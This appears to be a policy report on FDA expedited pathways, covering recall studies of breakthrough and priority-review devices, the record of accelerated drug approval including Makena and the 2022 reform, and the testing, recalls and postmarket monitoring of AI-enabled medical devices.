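A study of an earlier scheme, priority review, does suggest that expedited devices fare worse. Caroline Ong, Vy Ly and Rita Redberg examined all 230 class III devices that the FDA approved from 2005 to 2015. According to MedTech Dive, 18 of the 29 devices with priority review had been recalled by mid-2018, compared with 60 of the 201 with standard review. The priority group is small, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Recalls in that group also came a median of 6.5 months sooner after the device went on sale, and class I recalls 9.5 months sooner (Mezher, 2020, *Priority reviews for class III devices increase likelihood of recalls, study finds*).

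Rushed reviews are unlikely to have caused the recalls, because priority reviews took longer, a median of 21 months compared with 14. The priority devices were newer and more complex, which could explain both the slow reviews and the recalls. The researchers did not find more adverse events overall among the priority devices.

*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of possible causes. It tracked recalls until July 2025 for 193 treatment devices that the FDA approved through PMA from 2014 to 2023. Of these, 68 (35.2%) had a serious recall, a median of 2.6 years after approval, and 20 (10.4%) had a class I recall.

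Breakthrough status had no significant association with recalls, and neither did most other characteristics of the devices, their trials and their review. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, lists the exceptions. Serious recalls were more common among devices that support or sustain life (46.7%, compared with 30.1% of the rest). They were also more common where the FDA had required a post-approval study (40.0%, compared with 22.6%), perhaps because it orders studies of the devices it is most concerned about, or because the studies reveal faults.

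The result for breakthrough status weakens the claim that speed causes recalls, but doesn't disprove it. Kadakia's team found only 34 breakthrough treatments with PMA by September 2024, so Mooghali's sample probably held about 30. With so few, the recall rates of breakthrough and other devices would have to differ by roughly 19 percentage points to reach statistical significance. A 32-point gap like the one in the priority-review study would probably have shown up, but a 10-point gap could easily have gone unnoticed. Breakthrough devices were also among the newest in the sample, so there had been less time for problems to appear.

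Weak evidence before approval seems a more likely cause of recalls than speed. In Mooghali's study, class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose pivotal study had a single group of patients and no controls, 12.4% of those whose study compared its patients with earlier patients, and 6.3% of those whose study had a control group treated at the same time. These percentages rest on only 20 devices with a class I recall, and companies may skip control groups more often for the riskiest treatments, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

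Even a good trial may end too soon to catch a fault. The pivotal studies in Mooghali's sample typically followed patients for six to nine months, but half the recalls came more than 2.6 years after approval. About 72% of the recalls had causes that predated approval, most often in the design. Because many of these faults emerged only after wider and longer use, Mooghali's team called for better surveillance after sale.

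| Study | Devices | Route | Time on sale | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadakia and colleagues | 75 breakthrough treatments | All three | 2.4 years on average | 12% |
| Johnson | 160 breakthrough devices, including diagnostics | All three | Up to about 9 years, mostly under 3.5 | 10.6% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 193 high-risk treatments | PMA only | 1.6 to 11.6 years | 35.2% (serious recalls) |
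| Ong, Ly and Redberg | 29 devices with priority review | PMA only | 2.5 to 13.5 years | 62.1% |
| Ong, Ly and Redberg | 201 devices with standard review | PMA only | 2.5 to 13.5 years | 29.9% |

The 12% and the 35.2% cover different lengths of time, so they don't show that breakthrough devices are about three times as safe as high-risk devices in general. Mooghali's devices had been on sale for much longer, about six and a half years on average if the FDA approved them at a steady pace. Dividing first recalls by time at risk gives roughly five per 100 device-years for Kadakia's devices and seven for Mooghali's.

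The two groups also differed in regulatory route, with PMA for all of Mooghali's devices but fewer than half of Kadakia's. Dubin and colleagues found that PMA devices have a much higher recall rate than 510(k) devices, so route alone could account for the remaining difference. Kadakia's group had only nine recalls, too few to show which set of devices is safer.

### The case for the program

Kadakia's team credits the program with bringing more devices to market than earlier schemes did. The FDA authorised 178 devices through expedited review from 1991 to 2015, about seven a year. From 2016 to September 2024, it authorised 127 breakthrough devices, about 14 a year. Of the 34 treatments with premarket approval in the study, 23 were the first of their kind, and 14 went on sale in the United States before any other country.

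It is less clear how much time the program saves. The FDA met its ordinary deadline for 22 of the 30 high-risk devices that had one, but that deadline only covers the time after a company submits its application. The agency argues that the main saving comes earlier, because a company that has already talked to reviewers can avoid running the wrong trial. That is plausible, particularly for a small firm with an unfamiliar technology, but the studies of the program don't measure it. They also don't show how much patients gained from getting the devices sooner, and the trials often can't show this either, because half the primary endpoints were surrogates.

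Vinay Rathi, one of Kadakia's co-authors, told the Ohio State University College of Medicine that the program can give patients faster access to devices, but that tougher assessment would help ensure that the devices really are breakthroughs. The team wants the FDA to grant the designation more selectively and to require a plan for clinical testing first. If a device relied on a surrogate endpoint or missed its main endpoint, they would require a later study of whether it benefits patients.

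They also suggest that Congress let the FDA require such studies to begin by the time of authorisation, and withdraw the designation if the results are poor, as it already can for drugs. Withdrawing the designation would not by itself take a device off the market, because the FDA decides separately whether the device may be sold.

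## Approval now, proof later: accelerated approval of drugs

Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require drug companies to start confirmatory trials before their drugs go on sale. Congress added this power after 30 years in which companies often finished these trials late. Nearly every accelerated approval comes with at least one confirmatory trial, while many breakthrough devices need no later study. The drug pathway is therefore the best record of what happens when a regulator lets companies sell a product before proving its benefit.

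The pathway grew out of the AIDS crisis. A 1962 law required rigorous trials before approval, and people with HIV were dying while they waited for the results. In 1992 the FDA began approving drugs for serious conditions on earlier signs of benefit, as Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) recount in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, infectious diseases accounted for 65% of accelerated approvals in the first decade and cancer for 83% in the third. Small biotechnology companies have come to depend on the pathway because it lets them earn revenue sooner.

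### What a surrogate endpoint can miss

Some surrogate endpoints are validated, meaning a body of evidence shows they reliably predict how a treatment will affect patients' health or survival. Lower LDL cholesterol is one, so a drug that lowers it can get ordinary approval. A drug can get accelerated approval based on a surrogate that lacks such evidence, as long as the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

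A surrogate can mislead even if it tracks the clinical outcome closely. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer because their disease was milder to begin with. If so, a drug that shrinks tumours might not lengthen anyone's life. It takes trials to find out whether changing the surrogate with a treatment also changes the outcome.

Surrogates also tend to capture a drug's intended effect and miss its harms. If a cancer drug's effect on tumours saves five patients in a hundred and its side effects kill another five, the drug will look successful on scans but survival won't change. Something like this happened with Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm the benefit, and the FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of any gain in survival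 partly to deaths caused by the treatment.

Sometimes a drug's effect on the surrogate is too small. Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which boys lack a muscle protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought that raising dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level would be reasonably likely to help. In the trials, dystrophin stayed below 1%, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

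### How many trials finish, and when

Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, tracked 177 trials that the FDA required for 140 indications (approved uses of a drug) between January 2012 and July 2021. By mid-September 2021, 100 of the trials were complete or due, and 54 of those were late. Companies eventually satisfied the FDA on 27 of the late trials, typically a year after the deadline, and gave up the indication for another three. The other 24 were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

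The study also reports that the FDA allowed a median of 3.5 years from approval for a trial, though companies often took longer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports the time actually taken for cancer drugs. The median was 3.1 years for the 102 indications that won full approval and 3.8 years for the 30 that companies or the FDA withdrew. Those medians leave out 34 approvals that were still open, so the typical wait is probably longer.

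Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers all diseases. The group, which supports the pathway, counted 344 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2024:

| Status | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 189 | 55% |
| Withdrawn | 45 | 13% |
| Still open | 110 | 32% |

The FDA had granted most of the open approvals, 87 of 110, within the previous five years. Of the 234 approvals with an outcome, 81% ended in full approval. The rate was similar for older approvals. Of the 111 that the FDA granted from 1992 to 2011, 88 (79%) had converted to full approval by the time of the 30-year analysis, while five still had trials pending after about a decade or more.

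The number of patients taking a drug while its trial is overdue is harder to establish. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (Dardouri and DiStefano, 2026) found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, 20 of them for cancer. It estimated how many Americans would be eligible for each drug, from about 334 for a treatment for synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, to between 33,700 and 36,500 for the lung cancer drug adagrasib. These figures are upper limits on exposure because many eligible patients never take the drug. The study gives no total.

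Insurance data give a better idea of actual use. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare took cancer drugs for indications that had only accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 30,000 of them (17%) took a drug for an indication that was later withdrawn.

### Why some trials run late

Confirmatory trials are more likely to be late if they start after the FDA approves the drug. A study of approvals from 2009 to 2019, summarised in MedPath's *FDA Accelerated Approval*, found that about 20% of confirmatory trials had not started by the time of approval (16% for cancer drugs and 37% for other drugs). Companies missed the FDA's deadline for 61% of the trials that started after approval and 37% of those already under way. For non-cancer drugs, companies missed the deadline for every trial that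 started after approval.

Tibau and colleagues found a wide gap among cancer drugs too. Drugs whose trial was under way at approval took a median of 2.8 years to win full approval, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Part of this gap arises because the time is counted from the first approval. A trial that begins two years before that approval will finish two years sooner than one that begins at approval, even if it runs no faster. The head start still helps patients, provided that the company begins the trial earlier and the FDA doesn't just approve the drug later.

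Safer and more effective drugs also tended to get full approval sooner. If the confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer, full approval came after a median of 2.2 years, against 3.7 years if it did not. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning at approval took 4.6 years, and those without it took 2.9. This may be partly because a large benefit shows up sooner and in fewer patients. But a company also has little reason to hurry a trial that it expects to fail while the drug is earning money, and Deshmukh and colleagues note that delays have few consequences for manufacturers. The data can't separate the two explanations. Either way, patients and doctors have reason to be warier of a drug whose trial is late, as Tibau and colleagues advise.

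Approval can slow a trial down. A patient who joins a randomised trial may get a placebo or an older treatment, and few people will accept that risk if their doctor can prescribe the new drug. Doctors who regard the drug as standard care may also be reluctant to have their patients' treatment assigned at random. The problem is smaller if the trial tests the drug at an earlier stage of the disease, for which it isn't yet approved.

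### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had one premature birth. The FDA approved it based on a trial in 463 women, in which births before 37 weeks fell from 54.9% on placebo to 36.3% on the drug. The trial did not show that the babies were healthier, and it was not designed to test this. The FDA accepted fewer early births as a stand-in for healthier babies and required a larger trial to confirm the link.

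Most of the dates come from Brennan's *Makena Withdrawal?* (2019) and *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (2023) by Witten, the FDA official who presided over the final hearing.

| Date | Event | Years since approval |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Confirmatory trial begins | – |
| February 2011 | FDA grants accelerated approval | 0 |
| October 2018 | Last patient visit in the trial | 7.7 |
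| March 2019 | Manufacturer announces that the trial failed | 8.1 |
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9–7 for withdrawal | 8.7 |
| October 2020 | FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 9.7 |
| October 2022 | Public hearing; advisers vote 14–1 for withdrawal | 11.7 |
| April 2023 | FDA withdraws approval | 12.2 |

The company was due to finish its two required studies in 2016 and 2018, but later got two more years for each. AMAG, which had bought the drug in 2014 for $675 million, sold about $973 million of it from 2015 to 2017.

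The trial enrolled more than 1,700 women and found no benefit. About 11% of women on Makena and 11.5% on placebo gave birth early, and 5.6% and 5.0% of their babies, respectively, had serious complications. But only 22% of participants were American, while 61% came from Russia and Ukraine, so most were outside the population for whom American doctors had been prescribing the drug. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* (Di Renzo, Tosto and colleagues, 2021) explains that recruitment in the United States was difficult because Makena was already standard care there. Some of the FDA's advisers concluded that the drug had come to market too soon, according to Pink Sheet's *AMAG’s Makena*.

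Covis, which had acquired AMAG, argued at the 2022 hearing that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk and so could not overturn the first trial's result. It proposed keeping Makena on sale for a high-risk group while it ran another study. FDA staff replied that the second trial was nearly four times as large and that they had found no benefit in any predefined subgroup or in women with several risk factors. The advisers agreed 15–0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies. Several stressed that nobody had proved the drug ineffective either. One, Dr Ellenberg, said that medicine was back where it had been "before anything was studied".

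They also disagreed about how to get a better answer. One adviser thought that withdrawing Makena would make women doubt the drug and refuse to join a trial. The patient representative thought that leaving it on sale would make it harder to recruit women. If she were asked to join a randomised trial while Makena was on sale, she said, "I would find a way to get it."

Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA forced off the market, Fortune (2023) reported. Avastin had lost only its breast cancer use, and every drug withdrawn earlier had been pulled by its manufacturer once the FDA made its intentions clear. Makena kept its approval for four years after the failed result. The formal proceedings took up 30 months of that: ten to grant a hearing, 14 to hold it and six to decide.

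### The 2022 reform

Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) in December 2022, after a row over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Earlier that year, federal inspectors had found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule. Under the new law, the FDA can:

- require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval;
- set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date;
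- use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

Companies must also report on their progress about every 180 days, where they used to report once a year.

The law leaves the FDA to decide what "under way" means. The agency's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposes that a trial is under way if it has a completion date consistent with diligent work, the company's progress and plans make that date believable, and patients have started to enrol. The FDA says it will generally require the trial to be under way before approval, and may require full enrolment by then if recruitment is likely to collapse afterwards. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

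Makena would have passed the basic test, because its trial began 15 months before approval. Only requiring full enrolment before approval would have addressed the problem, and that would have delayed the drug, perhaps by years. The stricter rule therefore gives up some of the speed that accelerated approval is meant to provide, in return for a trial that can settle whether the drug works.

The FDA can make exceptions to the rule that a confirmatory trial must be under way before accelerated approval, mainly for rare diseases. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The manufacturer had planned to pay for its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, and it had until early 2026 to begin enrolment. A small company may be unable to start the trial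 without the approval. The agency has been stricter with cancer drugs. Richard Pazdur, then its head of cancer drugs, said he would refuse accelerated approval if the trial was not under way, even for a product that seemed safe and effective, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

FDORA does less about approvals that rest on weak evidence from the start. In January 2025 the health department's inspector general reported on a sample of 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, which Axios (2025) named as Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and Makena. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. In two cases it had relied on analyses outside the company's original plan, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. FDORA had set up an internal council to oversee the pathway, and the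 inspector general wanted the FDA to define which applications must go to it. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation was closed in May 2026 without action.

The law also doesn't require the FDA to act on a failed trial. Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the main goal of its trial. Treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, while boys on placebo improved by 1.9. The FDA still gave it full approval for patients who could walk, because of gains on secondary measures that families considered meaningful. Several patients later died of acute liver failure.

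### Early signs of the law's effect

The clearest change is in the speed of contested withdrawals, though there have been only three. The FDA took 11 months to withdraw approval of Avastin for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw approval of Makena. Under the new procedure, it took seven months to withdraw approval of Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma.

Uncontested withdrawals continued in 2026. Xpovio lost its approval for a type of lymphoma on 30 April, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Tazverik lost both its cancer uses on 22 June, six years after approval. In its confirmatory trial, 5.7% of treated patients had developed new blood cancers, compared with none in the control group (Deo 2026, *Ipsen Voluntarily Withdraws Tazverik After Confirmatory Trial*). On 30 September the FDA withdrew its approval of Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that had worsened during or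 after chemotherapy, because a larger trial had not shown that patients lived longer (Attobrah 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

Zepzelca remains on sale for another use, so doctors can still prescribe it for the old one, though they may not do so often. A study described by Craven (2025) in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* found that prescriptions of such drugs fell soon after a failed trial, while the drugs were still available. Finishing the trial and publishing the result seems to protect some patients before any withdrawal takes effect.

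The broader trends are hard to credit to the law. The FDA withdrew six cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and 25 in the years since, but it began that campaign before Congress acted. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Most of the later period also predates the law. If the analysis grouped drugs by their approval date, the recent averages will be too low, because the slowest trials have not finished.

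The backlog of overdue trials offers some further evidence of improvement. Deshmukh and colleagues found 24 unfinished trials past their deadlines in 2021, and Dardouri and DiStefano also found 24 in January 2026, but the median delay had fallen from 1.8 years to 4.6 months. This evidence is weak because the two studies cover different sets of approvals, and a cluster of deadlines late in 2025 would lower the second median. In September 2026 Hilzenrath still reported, in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, that many studies the FDA had ordered were behind schedule or overdue.

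The FDA has also sometimes been slow to use its new powers. It refused full approval to Ocaliva, a treatment for liver disease, after a confirmatory trial failed in 2024, but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. The manufacturer withdrew Ocaliva in 2025 at the agency's request, after further safety concerns.

### The case for not waiting

Defenders of the pathway accept that some drugs will fail, and they think the system is working properly when a failed drug is promptly withdrawn. About four in five accelerated approvals with a known outcome have ended in full approval. The successes include early HIV drugs and Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says that accelerated approval made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner, a wait that some patients might not have survived.

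Even full approval doesn't always mean that a drug has been shown to help patients live longer or better. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials in the study by Tibau and colleagues showed that patients lived longer, and 14 of the 35 that reported on quality of life showed an improvement. More than half of accelerated approvals were confirmed with another surrogate measure, according to research cited by Naci and colleagues. Some of these drugs may do more good than the trials suggest, because patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which narrows the difference in survival.

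Even so, accelerated approval has extended patients' lives. Kaltenboeck and colleagues quote an estimate that early access to cancer drugs added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each. Naci and colleagues, who are more critical of the pathway, estimate that Medicare patients gained 76,164 years, or about five months each, compared with waiting for the confirmatory trials. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year of life gained.

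The gains behind those averages were very uneven. Three of the 90 approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the years gained. Only 45% of patients took a drug that had been shown to prolong life. In principle, the FDA could keep most of the benefit by approving a few outstanding drugs early and making the rest wait.

It is hard to tell early on which drugs will prove beneficial. People interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues thought a large effect on the surrogate was a good sign, and drugs with stronger early results tend to reach full approval faster. But of the 102 cancer indications that Tibau and colleagues followed to full approval, 62 had scored low for clinical benefit in their first trials, and at least 35 of those scored higher in the confirmatory trial. A stricter initial standard would have delayed many of them along with the failures.

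## Medical devices that contain AI

The FDA already regulates many AI products as medical devices. By September 2026 it had authorised 1,614 devices that contain AI, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) route, which relies on a device's similarity to an older one. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval (PMA). The FDA authorised six devices containing AI in 2015 and 335 in 2025.

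About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. None uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2026, however, the FDA gave breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's generative AI app for patients, according to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The record so far therefore comes from software built for particular medical tasks, and general-purpose models may behave differently.

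### What companies disclose about testing

Hospitals often can't find out how a company tested its AI. Of the public summaries for the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 323 (47%) gave no study design and 368 (53%) gave no sample size. Only 166 (24%) stated the device's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it correctly identifies. Just 31 described the patients' demographics, so a hospital could rarely check whether the patients in the study resembled its own. Six reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes such as survival.

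In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals. Of the 1,357 cleared devices, only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them forward in time. Three had a study of patient outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

Companies may have done tests that they never published, and FDA reviewers may have seen them. Many of these devices also don't need a trial that counts deaths. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber, researchers can test most of what matters by comparing its measurements with those of experts on stored scans. But the result may not hold for other patients or scanners, so the missing demographics are a problem.

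### Two studies of recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a recall. They had 182 recall events in total, counting each pairing of a device and a recall number separately. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

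Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. Lee's team put this share at about twice that for all 510(k) devices, and suggested that the 510(k) route may miss early failures of AI. Some of the difference arises because AI devices are new. By Mesko's yearly counts, roughly half of the 950 devices had been on sale for less than three years, so they had not had time for a late recall.

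The team also estimated the share of devices still free of recalls after each year, using a method that accounts for devices followed only briefly. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. Recalls of AI devices do seem to come early, but the five-year total of 8.2% is not unusual. Dubin's estimate for 510(k) devices in general works out at about 7% over five years if recalls are evenly spread.

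Lee's team then looked for characteristics associated with recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high if the company had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high if the company was publicly traded (2.4 to 14.6).

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

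| Type of device | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a clinical study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices with no information about a clinical study had 2.8 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The gap shrank after Ren's team adjusted for other differences. At any given time, a device with no study information was 39% more likely to have its first recall than a similar device with a study (hazard ratio 1.39).

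The 95% credible interval for that ratio is 0.84 to 3.52, meaning that if the statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in this range. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and 0.84 would mean that devices with missing information had fewer recalls, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one. Ren's team still reported an increased risk because it required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. The team did not list the lack of a clinical study as a risk factor, although devices without one had a slightly higher raw recall rate than devices with missing information.

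Ren's study therefore supports Lee's only weakly, and the two cover largely the same devices. However, the adjusted figure may be too low, because Ren's model also controlled for problems reported after the devices went on sale. If poor testing lets faults through and those faults cause recalls, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing.

### Hardware and large companies

The strongest clue in Ren's study is that devices combining software with hardware had 4.45 times the recall risk of software alone (1.92 to 10.66). The FDA's list of AI devices includes whole scanners, which can fail in ways that have nothing to do with AI. One recall was for lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head, and another was for a faulty lock that prevented scanning.

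Lee's team did not adjust for hardware. A company that adds an AI feature to a scanner may see little reason to run a clinical study, because the scanner closely resembles its predicate. If so, devices without validation would have more recalls partly because more of them are scanners.

Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee's team suggested that these companies face pressure from investors to launch products quickly. Hardware could also help explain the result, because large companies make most of the big machines. They also sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault. A small software company can often fix a fault with an update, and Lee's team could not count updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. Neither study adjusted for the number of units in use.

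Better testing could still prevent some recalls. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) traced half of the recalls of AI devices to the design of the device or its software, which a company settles before the first sale. Lee's team proposed that the FDA require prospective testing, or grant clearances that lapse unless the company produces confirmatory data. The second idea resembles accelerated approval of drugs, but because the clearance would lapse automatically, the FDA could avoid a long dispute like the one over Makena.

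### Faults that nobody reports

In Ren's data, recalls were closely associated with reports of problems. Eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both the FDA's adverse event database and a collection of European safety notices were recalled, compared with 22 of the 826 devices (2.7%) that appeared in neither.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor together accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may simply be more diligent about reporting. The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its own breakdown by product type implies at most 82%.

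Many reports were also incomplete or misleading. About 73% left out whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. The only two reports classed as deaths concerned users of the Dario monitor, and neither contained any sign that the device was to blame. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

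The larger problem, which better paperwork would not solve, is that an adverse event report describes one event, while many faults in AI show up only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 turn out to be ill. The device is badly wrong, since about 80 should have been ill. But no single healthy patient's case reveals the error, because each patient had a 20% chance of being healthy even if the prediction was right.

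A device can also become less useful when a hospital uses it on patients unlike those it was tested on. In an invented example, software flags 90% of people with a disease and clears 90% of people without it. The company tests it in a specialist clinic, and a hospital then uses it for general screening.

| | Specialist clinic | General screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 30 |
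| Ill patients flagged | 270 | 27 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 79% | 22% |

The software works as before, but most of its warnings are now false alarms. Doctors may start to ignore it and are unlikely to report that to the FDA as a malfunction. In practice, its accuracy may also change. Neither a change in the mix of patients (covariate shift) nor a change in how patients' characteristics relate to the disease (concept drift) counts as an adverse event.

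Babic and colleagues suggest that companies report every three months whether the training data or conditions of use have changed, and that they also check whether similar patients get similar results. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that companies would need data from hospitals to do this well, because they may not know that a hospital's patients have changed.

### Approving software changes in advance

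The FDA reviews one version of a device, but the company may want to retrain the device's AI many times afterward. A significant change normally requires a new 510(k) application, or a supplement if the device has premarket approval (PMA). Chen and colleagues found that software changes were a substantial cause of AI device recalls, which is a reason to review them. But repeated applications would slow improvements.

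A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve changes to a device in advance. The company submits the plan with its original application and can later make those changes without applying again. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA proposed these plans in 2019 and Congress authorised them in 2022, in the same law that reformed accelerated approval. The current guidance dates from August 2025 and covers all three routes to market, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

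A plan has three parts, which Vecchione lists in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in the brain on CT scans and has a sensitivity of 90%. Its plan might contain the following:

- **Planned changes:** The company will retrain the software every six months on new scans and extend it to a second make of scanner. The software will still look only for bleeding.
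- **Method:** Engineers will test each new version on 2,000 scans that they have not used for training. They will release it only if it finds at least 90% of bleeds overall and at least 88% on each make of scanner, with no more false alarms than the original.
- **Impact assessment:** Retraining on the second make could make the software worse on the first, so the company will report results for each separately.

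The first new version finds 93% of bleeds and passes every test, so the company releases it and updates the label. The next version finds 94% overall but only 84% on the second make of scanner, so the company can't release it. The company then decides the software should also look for skull fractures. The plan doesn't cover that, so the company has to submit a new application.

This plan compares every version with a fixed standard. If it allowed each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, seven updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 83% without breaking the rules. That would repeat the predicate creep seen in 510(k) devices, but within a single product and without the FDA reviewing each step.

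A change control plan also covers only the changes a company makes to its software, so it offers little protection when unchanged software is used on a different mix of patients.

### What the FDA has done about monitoring

Since 2025 the FDA has mostly been asking for advice on how to monitor AI devices in use. On 30 September 2025 it requested comments on how to measure their real-world performance, including which data to use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Congress then gave the agency 90 days from the passage of its 2026 budget to report whether it needed new legal powers for this kind of monitoring.

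In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Its ideas include monitoring in proportion to risk, which would cover both the device and its foundation model, the general-purpose model on which the company built the device (law firm Katten). A device maker may not control that model, so another company's update could change how the device behaves.

The paper contains 26 questions and no rules. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper's ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers. More than 500 comments followed, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA has since made guidance on AI a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

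None of these steps requires a company to measure how accurate its device is in use, though the FDA's TEMPO pilot does collect data on some digital health products. Meanwhile, the FDA has relaxed its policies on wellness products and on software that supports doctors' decisions, and has considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review. Monitoring devices after sale becomes more important if officials check them less beforehand.

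### Which devices to monitor

Monitoring every AI device closely would be expensive, because someone has to find out which of its answers were right. Suppose a hospital uses software that detects a disease with a sensitivity of 90%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 85%. It would need about 315 patients known to have the disease, by a standard calculation. If 3% of the people it scans have the disease, it would have to establish the true diagnosis for about 10,500 people to find that many patients.

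*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes limiting extra monitoring to devices that could do real harm and whose output is unpredictable, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Other devices would remain under the existing safety rules. The paper argues that broad requirements would delay useful products and give rich hospitals an advantage over poor ones, which can less easily afford the added cost. It also notes that the FDA lacks the staff for much wider surveillance and has limited power to order studies under section 522.

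They propose two kinds of monitoring. For devices that adapt to new data but have a predictable underlying design, the company's original test would be repeated periodically, and less often if the results stayed stable. For devices that are unpredictable by design, hospitals would use electronic health records to collect errors and other warning signs. Hospitals with the same device would pool their results in a registry without sharing individual patients' records. If ten hospitals shared the work in the example above, each would need to follow up about 1,050 people.

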